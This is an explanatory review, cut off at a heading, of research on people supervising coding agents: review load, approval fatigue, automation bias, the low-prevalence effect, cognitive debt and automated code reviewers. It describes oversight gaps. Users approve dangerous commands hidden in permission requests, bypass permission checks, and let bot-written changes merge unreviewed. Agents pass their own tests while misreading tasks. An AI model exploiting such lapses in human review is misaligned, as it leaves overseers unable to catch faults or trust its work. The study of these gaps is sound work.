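A team can deliberately restore the restraint. In *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when input outgrows throughput, the only remedies are to slow the input or discard some of it. He cites OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open PRs, and notes that many PRs in such backlogs become too outdated to merge. Another project, Pi, automatically closes PRs from anyone its maintainers do not already trust.

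*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a version for companies that sets a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. It also recommends slipping known faults into the approval queue and recording how many the reviewers catch, which helps show whether a short queue means they are keeping up or approving whatever arrives.

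### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A drone's failure is usually visible and urgent. When a drone loses its GPS signal or runs low on battery, the pilot gets an alert, and Xu and colleagues' headset display also played a sound. A coding agent can fail visibly too, by crashing or failing a test, but it can also misunderstand the task and still finish on time with every test passing. In the gift-card example, an agent might remove the tax from gift cards and, by mistake, from everything customers buy with them. If no test covers those purchases, the shop may not find out until an accountant checks the tax return months later.

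This makes neglect time hard to measure, because often nobody notices when the work drops below an acceptable level. Run length has to be used instead, and it often overestimates neglect time. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 daily users of AI agents. One had caught an agent "looking at the wrong folder", so its neglect time had ended while it was still running. Ten of the 12 often watched their agents for errors of this kind, although most found the running log of the agent's steps too hard to follow.

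Engineers also have more freedom than drone pilots over when and whether to step in. They can leave a PR until the next morning, pass it to a colleague or an automated reviewer, or approve it unopened. Being able to wait is useful, since finished changes are rarely urgent and an engineer can review several in a quiet hour. But this freedom also makes interaction time partly a matter of choice. A drone soon sits idle if its pilot skips an interaction, whereas an engineer who skips a review still gets a merged change and a higher output figure. If an engineer reviewed nothing, interaction time would shrink to the few minutes it takes to write the instruction, and fan-out would become enormous.

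Passing the review to a colleague does not remove the work either. The engineer who runs the agents appears to have a higher fan-out, but the colleague has less time for other work. A company estimating how many agents its engineers can supervise has to count the hours everyone spends reviewing the code.

Code changes also depend on one another more than inspection drones do. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may rely on a function that the other is rewriting, so changes that work separately can fail together. Five agents make 10 pairs that could conflict, and 25 make 300. Most pairs will never conflict if the engineer divides the work well, and 11 of the 14 developers whom Long, Hosn and colleagues interviewed for *ParallelPilot* split up code and tasks to keep the agents' work separate. One had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

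Symphony reduces the problem by recording which tasks must wait for others. For example, agents at OpenAI waited to upgrade a software library until they had moved the project to a new build tool. This prevents some collisions, but only if an engineer or agent first recognizes the dependency.

### How many agents engineers run

Few studies look directly at engineers running several agents, and the largest ones count agents without examining the quality of supervision. Johnston and colleagues recorded how many Codex agents each user ran at once during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, compared with 10.7% of users inside OpenAI. Among the OpenAI users, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week. The median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on June 11. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent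 work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

The most agents an engineer runs at once in a week is a poor guide to how many run in a normal hour. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of Claude Code use, in which 84% of users peaked at one or two agents and 4.7% at four or more. Several agents were running in only 6.1% of all active time. Even users who had reached four or more spent about 80% of their time with one. The data omit helper agents that Claude Code starts by itself within a session, so they are closer to a count of the agents people were steering than of all the agents running.

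*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by the research organization METR, found a similar pattern among seven of METR's own technical staff. Six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents in January 2026. The seventh averaged 2.32 and had the largest estimated time savings. METR could not establish that running more agents caused the savings, and it cautioned that the additional tasks may have been less valuable.

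### Switching, forgetting and missed questions

At OpenAI, Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that most engineers could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions before switching between them became painful. Beyond that, productivity fell because engineers forgot which session was doing what, and long tasks stalled halfway through. This is a company's description of its own staff, with no published measurements to support it. However, Long and colleagues' interviews at Microsoft Research gave a similar range. Eight of the 14 developers interviewed usually ran three sessions. The most that any of them had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who had sent 20 small, isolated issues to agents in the cloud.

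All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the sessions. One returned to a window and could not remember what they had told the agent to do there. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response. Similarly, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the aircraft experiment. In a separate survey of the 16 participants in Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing, 11 had missed changes in an agent's status, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing an agent's decisions. Most of these 16 were fairly new to parallel agents, so practice might reduce some of these problems.

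Unpredictable run times also make it hard to choose something else to do while an agent works. One of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. The researchers then built a side panel that showed the agent's decisions during a run and let users ask about them. In a test with 16 people, the panel reduced switching and helped them notice what they had left out of their instructions, but their mental workload rose. Only four of the 12 interviewees were software engineers, and the test tasks included making a video, so the findings apply only partly to coding.

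Engineers report very different limits. Osmani, in *Your parallel Agent limit*, agrees with the programmer Simon Willison that running four agents in parallel can exhaust a person by 11 in the morning. Duthu (2026) writes in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* that he limited himself to two agents in March 2026 because a third was too much to keep track of. By June he sometimes ran a dozen and felt less frazzled, but reviewing their code had become his bottleneck. His experience suggests that the limit of three to five sessions applies to steering agents, and that an engineer who gets past it is then limited by how much code they can read.

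The change at OpenAI was similar but larger. After some teams adopted Symphony, their merged PRs rose by 500% in three weeks, to six times the earlier number. If each PR needed as much review as before, a reviewer who had spent one hour a day would now need six. Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that people still review the results, which come with aids such as a video of the new feature in use, but they give no figures for review time or faults. They also acknowledge that engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through, and that some results missed the point of the task entirely.

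The experiment by Long and colleagues is the most controlled of these studies. In its 20-minute sessions, the planning screen and dashboard raised the average peak from 2.31 agents to 3.25, but participants did not have to review code, handle PRs or merge anything. The experiment measured how many agents people can start, follow and answer, and left out the part of interaction time that grows with the size of the change. None of these studies measured how many faults an engineer misses as the number of agents rises.

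## Studies of people who approve the work of a machine

The number of faults a reviewer misses depends partly on how many they expect to find. Most of the evidence comes from jobs outside software, such as reading mammograms and screening baggage. Programmers have taken part in fewer experiments, most of which tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

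Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right. Automation bias means accepting its recommendation when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on both and explained them with a single model based on attention. Complacency occurred when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do for an engineer running several agents.

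Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of complacency, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Approvals without comments in a company's review records are ambiguous in the same way.

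Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace these requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only 6 that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

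Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than engineers working on their own code. The experiment had no comparison group with a less reliable agent, so its results cannot show which testers trusted Claude too much and which would never have recognized the danger.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

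About 62% of users have reduced the number of approval requests they get by bypassing permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so they are weak evidence of how well people find faults. But the difference suggests that users engage more with a decision that is large enough to argue about. A PR is closer to a plan in that respect, but a reviewer who receives dozens a day might start to treat them like permission requests.

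### Attention during a long session

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to decline over time. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 or more requests may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

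Older vigilance experiments may exaggerate the problem for code review. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, they used brief signals that were gone before an inattentive watcher noticed them. A diff, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, but people can still look at a diff without taking it in. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention.

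### Rare cancers and rare weapons

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in a laboratory search task in 2005. When they cut the target's frequency from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

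Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study.

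The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal clinical work and 12% in the session where half the cases were cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the later session. The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but Evans and colleagues argued that motivation was unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists should have cared more when they believed the patients were real.

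The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, but this difference was not statistically significant. People who demand stronger evidence before they report a problem would be expected to raise fewer false alarms and miss more problems. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found this pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much higher threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not change significantly.

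This habit is sensible in ordinary life, where an unlikely explanation is usually wrong. A code reviewer with this habit would see an odd line in an agent's change and assume there was a good reason for it.

### Fewer faults, but a larger share missed

If the effect carries over to code, reviewers will miss a larger share of agents' mistakes as the agents improve. Whether more mistakes get through in total depends on how fast the mistake rate falls and the miss rate rises. For example, suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its changes and its reviewer misses 12% of those mistakes, so 1.2% of changes contain a serious mistake that gets through. A better agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its changes, but its reviewer, who now expects good work, misses 30% of them, so the share falls to 0.3%. The two miss rates come from the radiologists.

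| | Older agent | Better agent | Better agent, five times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Share of faulty changes missed | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Faulty changes merged | 12 | 3 | 15 |

With the same output, the better agent reduces the number of faulty merges from 12 to 3, even though its reviewer is two and a half times as likely to miss a faulty change. Even if the reviewer approved everything unread, only 10 faulty changes would be merged. But if the team uses the better agent to produce more changes, the number of faulty merges is back to 12 at four times the output and reaches 15 at five times.

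A smaller drop in the fault rate could in theory lead the team to merge more faulty changes, even with no increase in output. If the fault rate fell only from 10% to 5% and the miss rate still rose from 12% to 30%, the number of faulty changes merged would rise from 12 to 15 in every 1,000. That is unlikely, because Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold moves further when the difference in frequency is larger, so a drop of five percentage points should move it only a little.

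Their analysis included few experiments with targets rarer than 1%, and the miss rate may rise steeply below that level. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of trials in which people searched for prohibited items in a game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In 100,000 searches at those rates, players would miss an item 80 times if it appeared in 1% of searches and 73 times if it appeared in 0.1%, so making the item ten times rarer would barely reduce the number missed.

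The rare and common items were different objects, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognize. Still, the result suggests that whether a reviewer catches a fault depends on how common that kind of fault is, as well as how common faults are overall. A reviewer who often finds missing tests in an agent's work may stay alert for them but overlook the one change in a thousand that exposes customer records.

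The effect may be weaker in code review than in these searches. The laboratory effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reminded them how rare the targets were. A code reviewer may not learn about a missed fault for months. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished. Finally, a reviewer can run the program or question its author, whereas a baggage screener relies mainly on an image.

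Expertise is unlikely to protect reviewers, however. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn despite many attempts to reduce it. A short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback did help in the laboratory, where people kept a lower threshold after the targets became rare again. A team could try this with old changes whose faults it already knows. But none of the experiments with programmers described below varied how often faults occurred, so the effect on code reviewers remains a prediction.

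### Accepting a wrong suggestion

The most direct evidence of automation bias would be programmers accepting wrong changes more often when they think a machine wrote them. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes incorrect. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether the revision was labeled AI or human.

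Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling a revision as the work of a person or a machine had no statistically supported effect, and it did not change the effect of complexity. People may therefore rely on whatever ready-made answer they are given, whoever wrote it. If so, the danger with agents comes more from the amount of difficult code they deliver than from any special trust in machines.

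This result concerns complexity rather than size, so it does not settle whether reviewers miss more in larger changes. There is even less evidence on time pressure. Kemerer and Paulk found that developers who reviewed their own code more slowly caught more defects, but the study did not randomly assign review speeds. In the visual-search experiments, tight time limits did not significantly strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Hurried reviewers may well miss more faults for other reasons, such as not reaching the end of the file.

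### Code labeled as AI-written

Labeling code as AI-generated might instead make reviewers more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools became available, but the researchers told participants that a fictional AI tool had generated certain parts. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given line labeled and others saw it unlabeled.

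Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated than at unlabeled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. Their eyes moved across both in steps of similar length, which Khojah and colleagues took as a sign that they read the labeled code no more thoroughly. The labels also highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which may explain some of the extra time. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not record how many each person found, so it is unknown whether participants found more faults when they looked longer.

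Earlier experiments found stronger reactions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes labeled as machine-written. In another, Tang and colleagues gave 28 students AI-generated code to check and repair. Those who knew an AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the participants could not reliably recognize AI-generated code on their own, and that telling them the code was AI-generated increased their workload.

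The reaction may fade as people get used to AI. In late 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 2026). Each piece came with a note on whether its author had used AI. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. Of these engineers, 98% used AI to write code themselves. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found that reviewers thought less of engineers who used AI, but only if the reviewers had not adopted it.

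Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the note, which was part of the description of the change. The note also named a human author who had used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to a change that an agent made unattended. Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment. Such a rule can easily raise the number of comments without anyone finding more faults.

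Butler and colleagues found that both junior and senior engineers judged the same code to be better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a principal engineer rather than a beginner. When a senior engineer submits an agent's work under her own name, her colleagues may therefore rate the code more highly because of her experience, even if she has barely read it.

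## What programmers understand of code that an AI wrote

A team can merge a correct change and still lose track of how its system works. The computer scientist Peter Naur described this loss in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs.

### A program as a theory in its makers' heads

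Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *Programming as Theory Building: A Summary* paraphrases it as knowledge that lets people do something, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In the shop that wrongly taxed gift cards, the programmer who fixed the fault knows that tax is due when a customer spends the card, so taxing the sale of the card would tax the same money twice. Her fifteen changed lines show only that gift cards are exempt, but because she knows the reason, she can answer new questions, such as how to tax a gift box that contains a card and a mug.

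She could write the reason down, but a document covers only the questions its writer thought of, and readers may not see how it applies to a new case. One of Naur's examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A second group set out to extend it, with the first group's full documentation and annotated code. Several of their proposed changes ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and would have ruined the design. The original programmers spotted the problems at once and suggested simpler changes. This is one anecdote, and the second group may just have read carelessly, but it shows that programmers can have the documents without having the theory.

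Naur argues that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding the theory. Naur was describing programmers who leave, but a team that delegates its code to agents could stay together for years without building the theory.

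### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, describes a student team that was building a product at speed in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). The team stalled in week eight because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, the long-term cost of shortcuts in the code. The larger problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

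Storey distinguishes technical debt from cognitive debt, which is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, which is the lack of a written record of the system's goals, constraints and reasons. The shop has cognitive debt if nobody there can explain why gift cards are exempt from tax, and intent debt if no document gives the reason. A clear note removes the intent debt, but the cognitive debt remains if nobody has read it. If only one programmer remembers the reason and she hasn't written it down, the shop has intent debt, and it will also have cognitive debt once she leaves.

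Other researchers define the problem slightly differently. Storey credits Alakmeh and colleagues with the term comprehension debt, the growing gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. By this definition, a team has no cognitive debt from a component it doesn't understand if it never needs to change or repair that component.

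### How the debt builds

Programmers who write code by hand, even badly, have to form some idea of how it works, but they can accept an agent's code without forming one. Storey uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that it raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, which may explain why teams don't notice what they no longer understand.

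Suppose an agent fixes the gift-card fault by creating a list of untaxed products. The engineer who assigned the task did not write the list, and the colleague who reviews the change skims and approves it. Skimming may be getting more common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of PRs with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21% at one company.

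A month later, the shop starts accepting charity donations, and another agent adds them to the list. The list does not record that donations are never taxed, while the money on a gift card is taxed when the customer spends it. When the shop wants a forecast of the tax it will collect as customers spend their cards, a third agent adds up everything on the list, including the donations. All the tests pass because each agent wrote tests to match its own reading of the list. The third reviewer can catch the mistake only by knowing what the list meant in the first change, which neither the engineer nor the first reviewer worked out.

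### What would count as repayment

Storey lists several warning signs of cognitive debt: changes have unexpected results, developers avoid touching parts of the system, newcomers take a long time to become useful, and the team depends on the one or two people who understand the system. Badly written code can cause all of these too, so they are weak evidence of cognitive debt by themselves. Asking developers to predict the effect of a change before they make it would be a more direct test, and a team that gets better at such predictions has reduced its cognitive debt.

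Storey recommends that developers explain to one another code they did not write, and that they examine failures together. Since agents can produce code with little effort, a team can also have one rebuild a feature with a different design to help people understand it. To reduce intent debt, she recommends recording each important decision when the team makes it, along with the reasons and the rejected alternatives, which may be impossible to recover later. Osmani suggests having the agent attach a log to each PR of what it was trying to do and what it ruled out. This preserves reasons with little effort, but people still have to read and understand the log. Storey warns that AI-generated documentation can give a team the appearance of understanding and make the debt harder to detect.

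In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes her own tool, which developers use to write guided routes through a system, linking users' needs and design decisions to the code and tests. An AI points out what is missing or outdated, but by default a person writes the explanation. One evening, Storey made more than 20 changes to the tool with AI help and recorded none of them in its own map. The next day, the AI check found that one change contradicted a decision record still marked as accepted, so a new colleague who trusted that record would have believed the opposite of what the code did.

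Storey found writing the missing explanations tedious, but they helped her resume the work some weeks later. She presents the tool as a design proposal and has not yet tested whether it reduces either debt. She plans to compare tours written by people with tours written by AI, including how well readers can then predict the software's behavior.

### Knowledge of code just written

Experiments have measured how well people understand a program they have just finished with AI help. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people: 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person completed two tasks, such as adding features to a Snake game, with up to 75 minutes for each. They could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other. An AI model then generated questions about each person's own code, and the research team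 discarded the poor questions and graded the answers. Participants could look at their code while answering but could not use AI or the web.

With AI, the median participant completed 84% of the task instead of 35%, but answered 87.5% of the questions correctly instead of 100%. Some questions were about where the code did something, such as calculating the length of a game, and others were open questions about how the participant had approached a problem and why. RDEL's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a newsletter article on the study, reports that the drop in correct answers was statistically significant only for the open questions. This fits Naur's argument, since participants can find a line by reading the code but cannot give their reason for a choice the AI made.

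The loss was modest, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the AI users because they had more finished code to understand. RDEL reports that the professionals and researchers showed a similar loss, but there were too few of them for it to be statistically significant. The largest drop, from a median of 100% to 67%, came when participants wrote a set of tests from scratch, which was also the task where AI raised output most. Only 12 master's students did that task, about half of them with AI, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

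In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, solved three short problems in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the search group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about their work without the code in front of them, and the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot much in between, so the ChatGPT group had probably taken in less to begin with. The ChatGPT group also regarded only 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the search group.

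Some of these questions covered general programming concepts, so the scores reflect more than the students' knowledge of their own programs. Both experiments also had people work alongside the AI on small tasks. An engineer who gives a task to a background agent sees less of the work as it happens, and may learn less unless she makes up for it in review.

### Learning a new library

General programming skill is different from knowledge of one system. An expert who joins the online shop can debug almost anything but doesn't know why gift cards are on the list. A company can hire people with general skill or train them on exercises, but only a former employee would already know its system. An experienced engineer who delegates everything to agents might keep most of her skill and still know very little about the code she is responsible for.

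The best-known experiment on AI and programmers' understanding, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), is about general skill. The 52 participants were developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use a chat assistant that could write complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's main concepts.

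The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives a slightly wider gap in its summary, with average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average developer without AI would have beaten about 77% of the AI group if scores followed a bell curve. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 developers without AI did not.

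The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill that matters a great deal to a reviewer. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
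|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

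Some people evidently learned well with AI, even when it wrote their code, but the groups were tiny and the developers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more skilled from the start, so it is uncertain whether requiring everyone to ask would raise scores.

Research on other skills suggests that how people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked it for help did worse once it was gone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with these contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and screening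 out those who used it instead of practicing. Yao points out that two such programmers can produce the same work with AI despite having very different skills, so their managers could not tell them apart by output.

### When another developer takes over the code

The evidence on whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change is more reassuring. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and others without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI.

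The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. Neither this difference (p = 0.56) nor the difference in the quality of the resulting code was statistically significant. Borg and colleagues therefore found no maintainability penalty, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. The plausible range for the difference in time ran from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, or about a fifth of the median for code written without AI. The researchers had hoped for at least 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, so they could reliably detect only a large effect.

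More importantly, all the developers in the second phase were new to the code. The experiment tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for a newcomer to learn, and it apparently was not much harder, if at all. It did not test whether people who produced the code with AI knew it less well than those who wrote it themselves. A team could have readable code that none of its members has read. Borg and colleagues name cognitive debt as a subject for future research.

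They also name code bloat. Four of the 39 AI users in the first phase added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody in the other group added more than 660. Two of those four solutions had the highest quality scores in the group, partly because the score penalizes confusing code but not excess code. The experiment ran in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

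Observational research on real projects is less encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced Copilot. They found that code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards, and that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. Borg and colleagues also cite a study of 806 GitHub projects in which adopting the Cursor editor led to much more code, greater complexity and more warnings from automated checks. Neither study was randomized, so other factors may have contributed. But both cover the cumulative effect of many code changes, which a task of two or three hours cannot.

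### Whether an agent's explanation is enough

Storey accepts the common objection that no engineer ever understood all of a large system. Research from the 1980s found that understanding was spread across many people, and programmers have long copied code from websites without understanding it. She replies that a team needs only enough shared understanding to change the system safely, but that AI lets gaps in that understanding grow faster and makes them harder to detect. In an older system, colleagues could often find the person who wrote a part and ask about it, but for a part written by an agent, there may never have been anyone to ask.

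A newer objection is that nobody on the team needs to already understand the code, because an agent can read it and explain it on demand. The agent can search every file in minutes and remains available when engineers leave. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two developers who had the AI write their code and then asked about it also got the best scores. Some practitioners go further and argue that engineers often don't need to understand the code at all, just as managers have always relied on work they could not do themselves. If Tavantzis and colleagues' definition is right, an agent that explains code well enough reduces the debt even if engineers learn nothing, because they need to know less in advance.

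But an agent can recover what the code does more reliably than why it does it. An agent can tell an engineer that the shop's list exempts gift cards and donations from tax. If nobody recorded why gift cards are exempt, the agent has to guess, and an engineer who doesn't know the reason may not notice a wrong guess. Records help only while they are accurate. An agent that relied on Storey's outdated decision record would have confidently explained a design the software no longer had.

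The disagreement matters most during an outage, when engineers have little time to check an explanation. Osmani warns that a change nobody understood eventually becomes "someone's on-call incident". In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), an interview study at the bank BNY Mellon, developers who knew their code deeply felt they could fix production problems faster. The study did not measure repair times or compare these developers with engineers who had an agent to explain unfamiliar code.

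A convincing experiment would give engineers of similar skill the same broken system to repair. Some would have written or closely reviewed the failing part, and others would never have seen it. Both groups could use agents, since a company that uses agents to write code would also use them in an outage. The researchers would measure how long each group took to restore service, how often it found the real cause, and how often its repairs made things worse.

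Some of the faults should be ordinary bugs that an agent can find in the code, and others should depend on a reason that nobody wrote down. In some trials, the agent should give a wrong explanation or be unavailable, since an outage can also cut off the agent. If the newcomers did as well in every case, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a serious delay, having an agent explain the code on demand would be enough for outages of this kind. If they fell behind only when the reason was unrecorded, teams would need to keep better records of their decisions but could read less of the code.

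Companies could also look for evidence in their own incident records by comparing recovery times for code that an on-call engineer had written or discussed in review with those for code that no on-call engineer knew. However, engineers tend to read the riskiest code most closely, and its failures may be the hardest to fix, so close reading could appear to slow recovery even if it helped.

Even if understanding the code speeds up repairs, it may not be worth the time for every team. If a team spends ten hours a week keeping up with its agents' code, and this shortens each of four outages a year by half an hour, it works about 500 hours a year to avoid two hours of downtime. That might be worthwhile for a payment network, but probably not for a small shop, unless the reading also prevented faults or made later changes easier.

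## Tests of automated code reviewers

When people cannot read every change closely, a team can give part of the reading to an automated reviewer. The company that He and colleagues studied coped with the extra volume mainly in this way. Whether this works depends on how many faults the reviewer finds and whether it misses the same ones as the agent that wrote the code.

### From a diff to a ranked list of findings

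The simplest automated reviewers send the diff to a model once and post the reply. Newer ones use several agents. In the system Anthropic sells, the agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of fault. For example, if a coding agent is asked to stop taxing gift cards and removes the tax from everything in the shop, one reviewing agent might flag that the new code never checks whether a product is a gift card. Another might flag that an empty order could crash the checkout page.

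A verification step then checks each finding against how the code behaves. If another file already blocks empty orders, the system drops the second warning. It merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's PRs with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many faults the system found or missed. At launch, the system left approval to people. The company's newer *Claude Approvals*, in public beta, lets a team decide where Claude may approve changes. Under some settings, a PR that a bot wrote can merge without any person looking at it, so no one would catch a fault the automated reviewer missed.

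### Missed faults and false alarms

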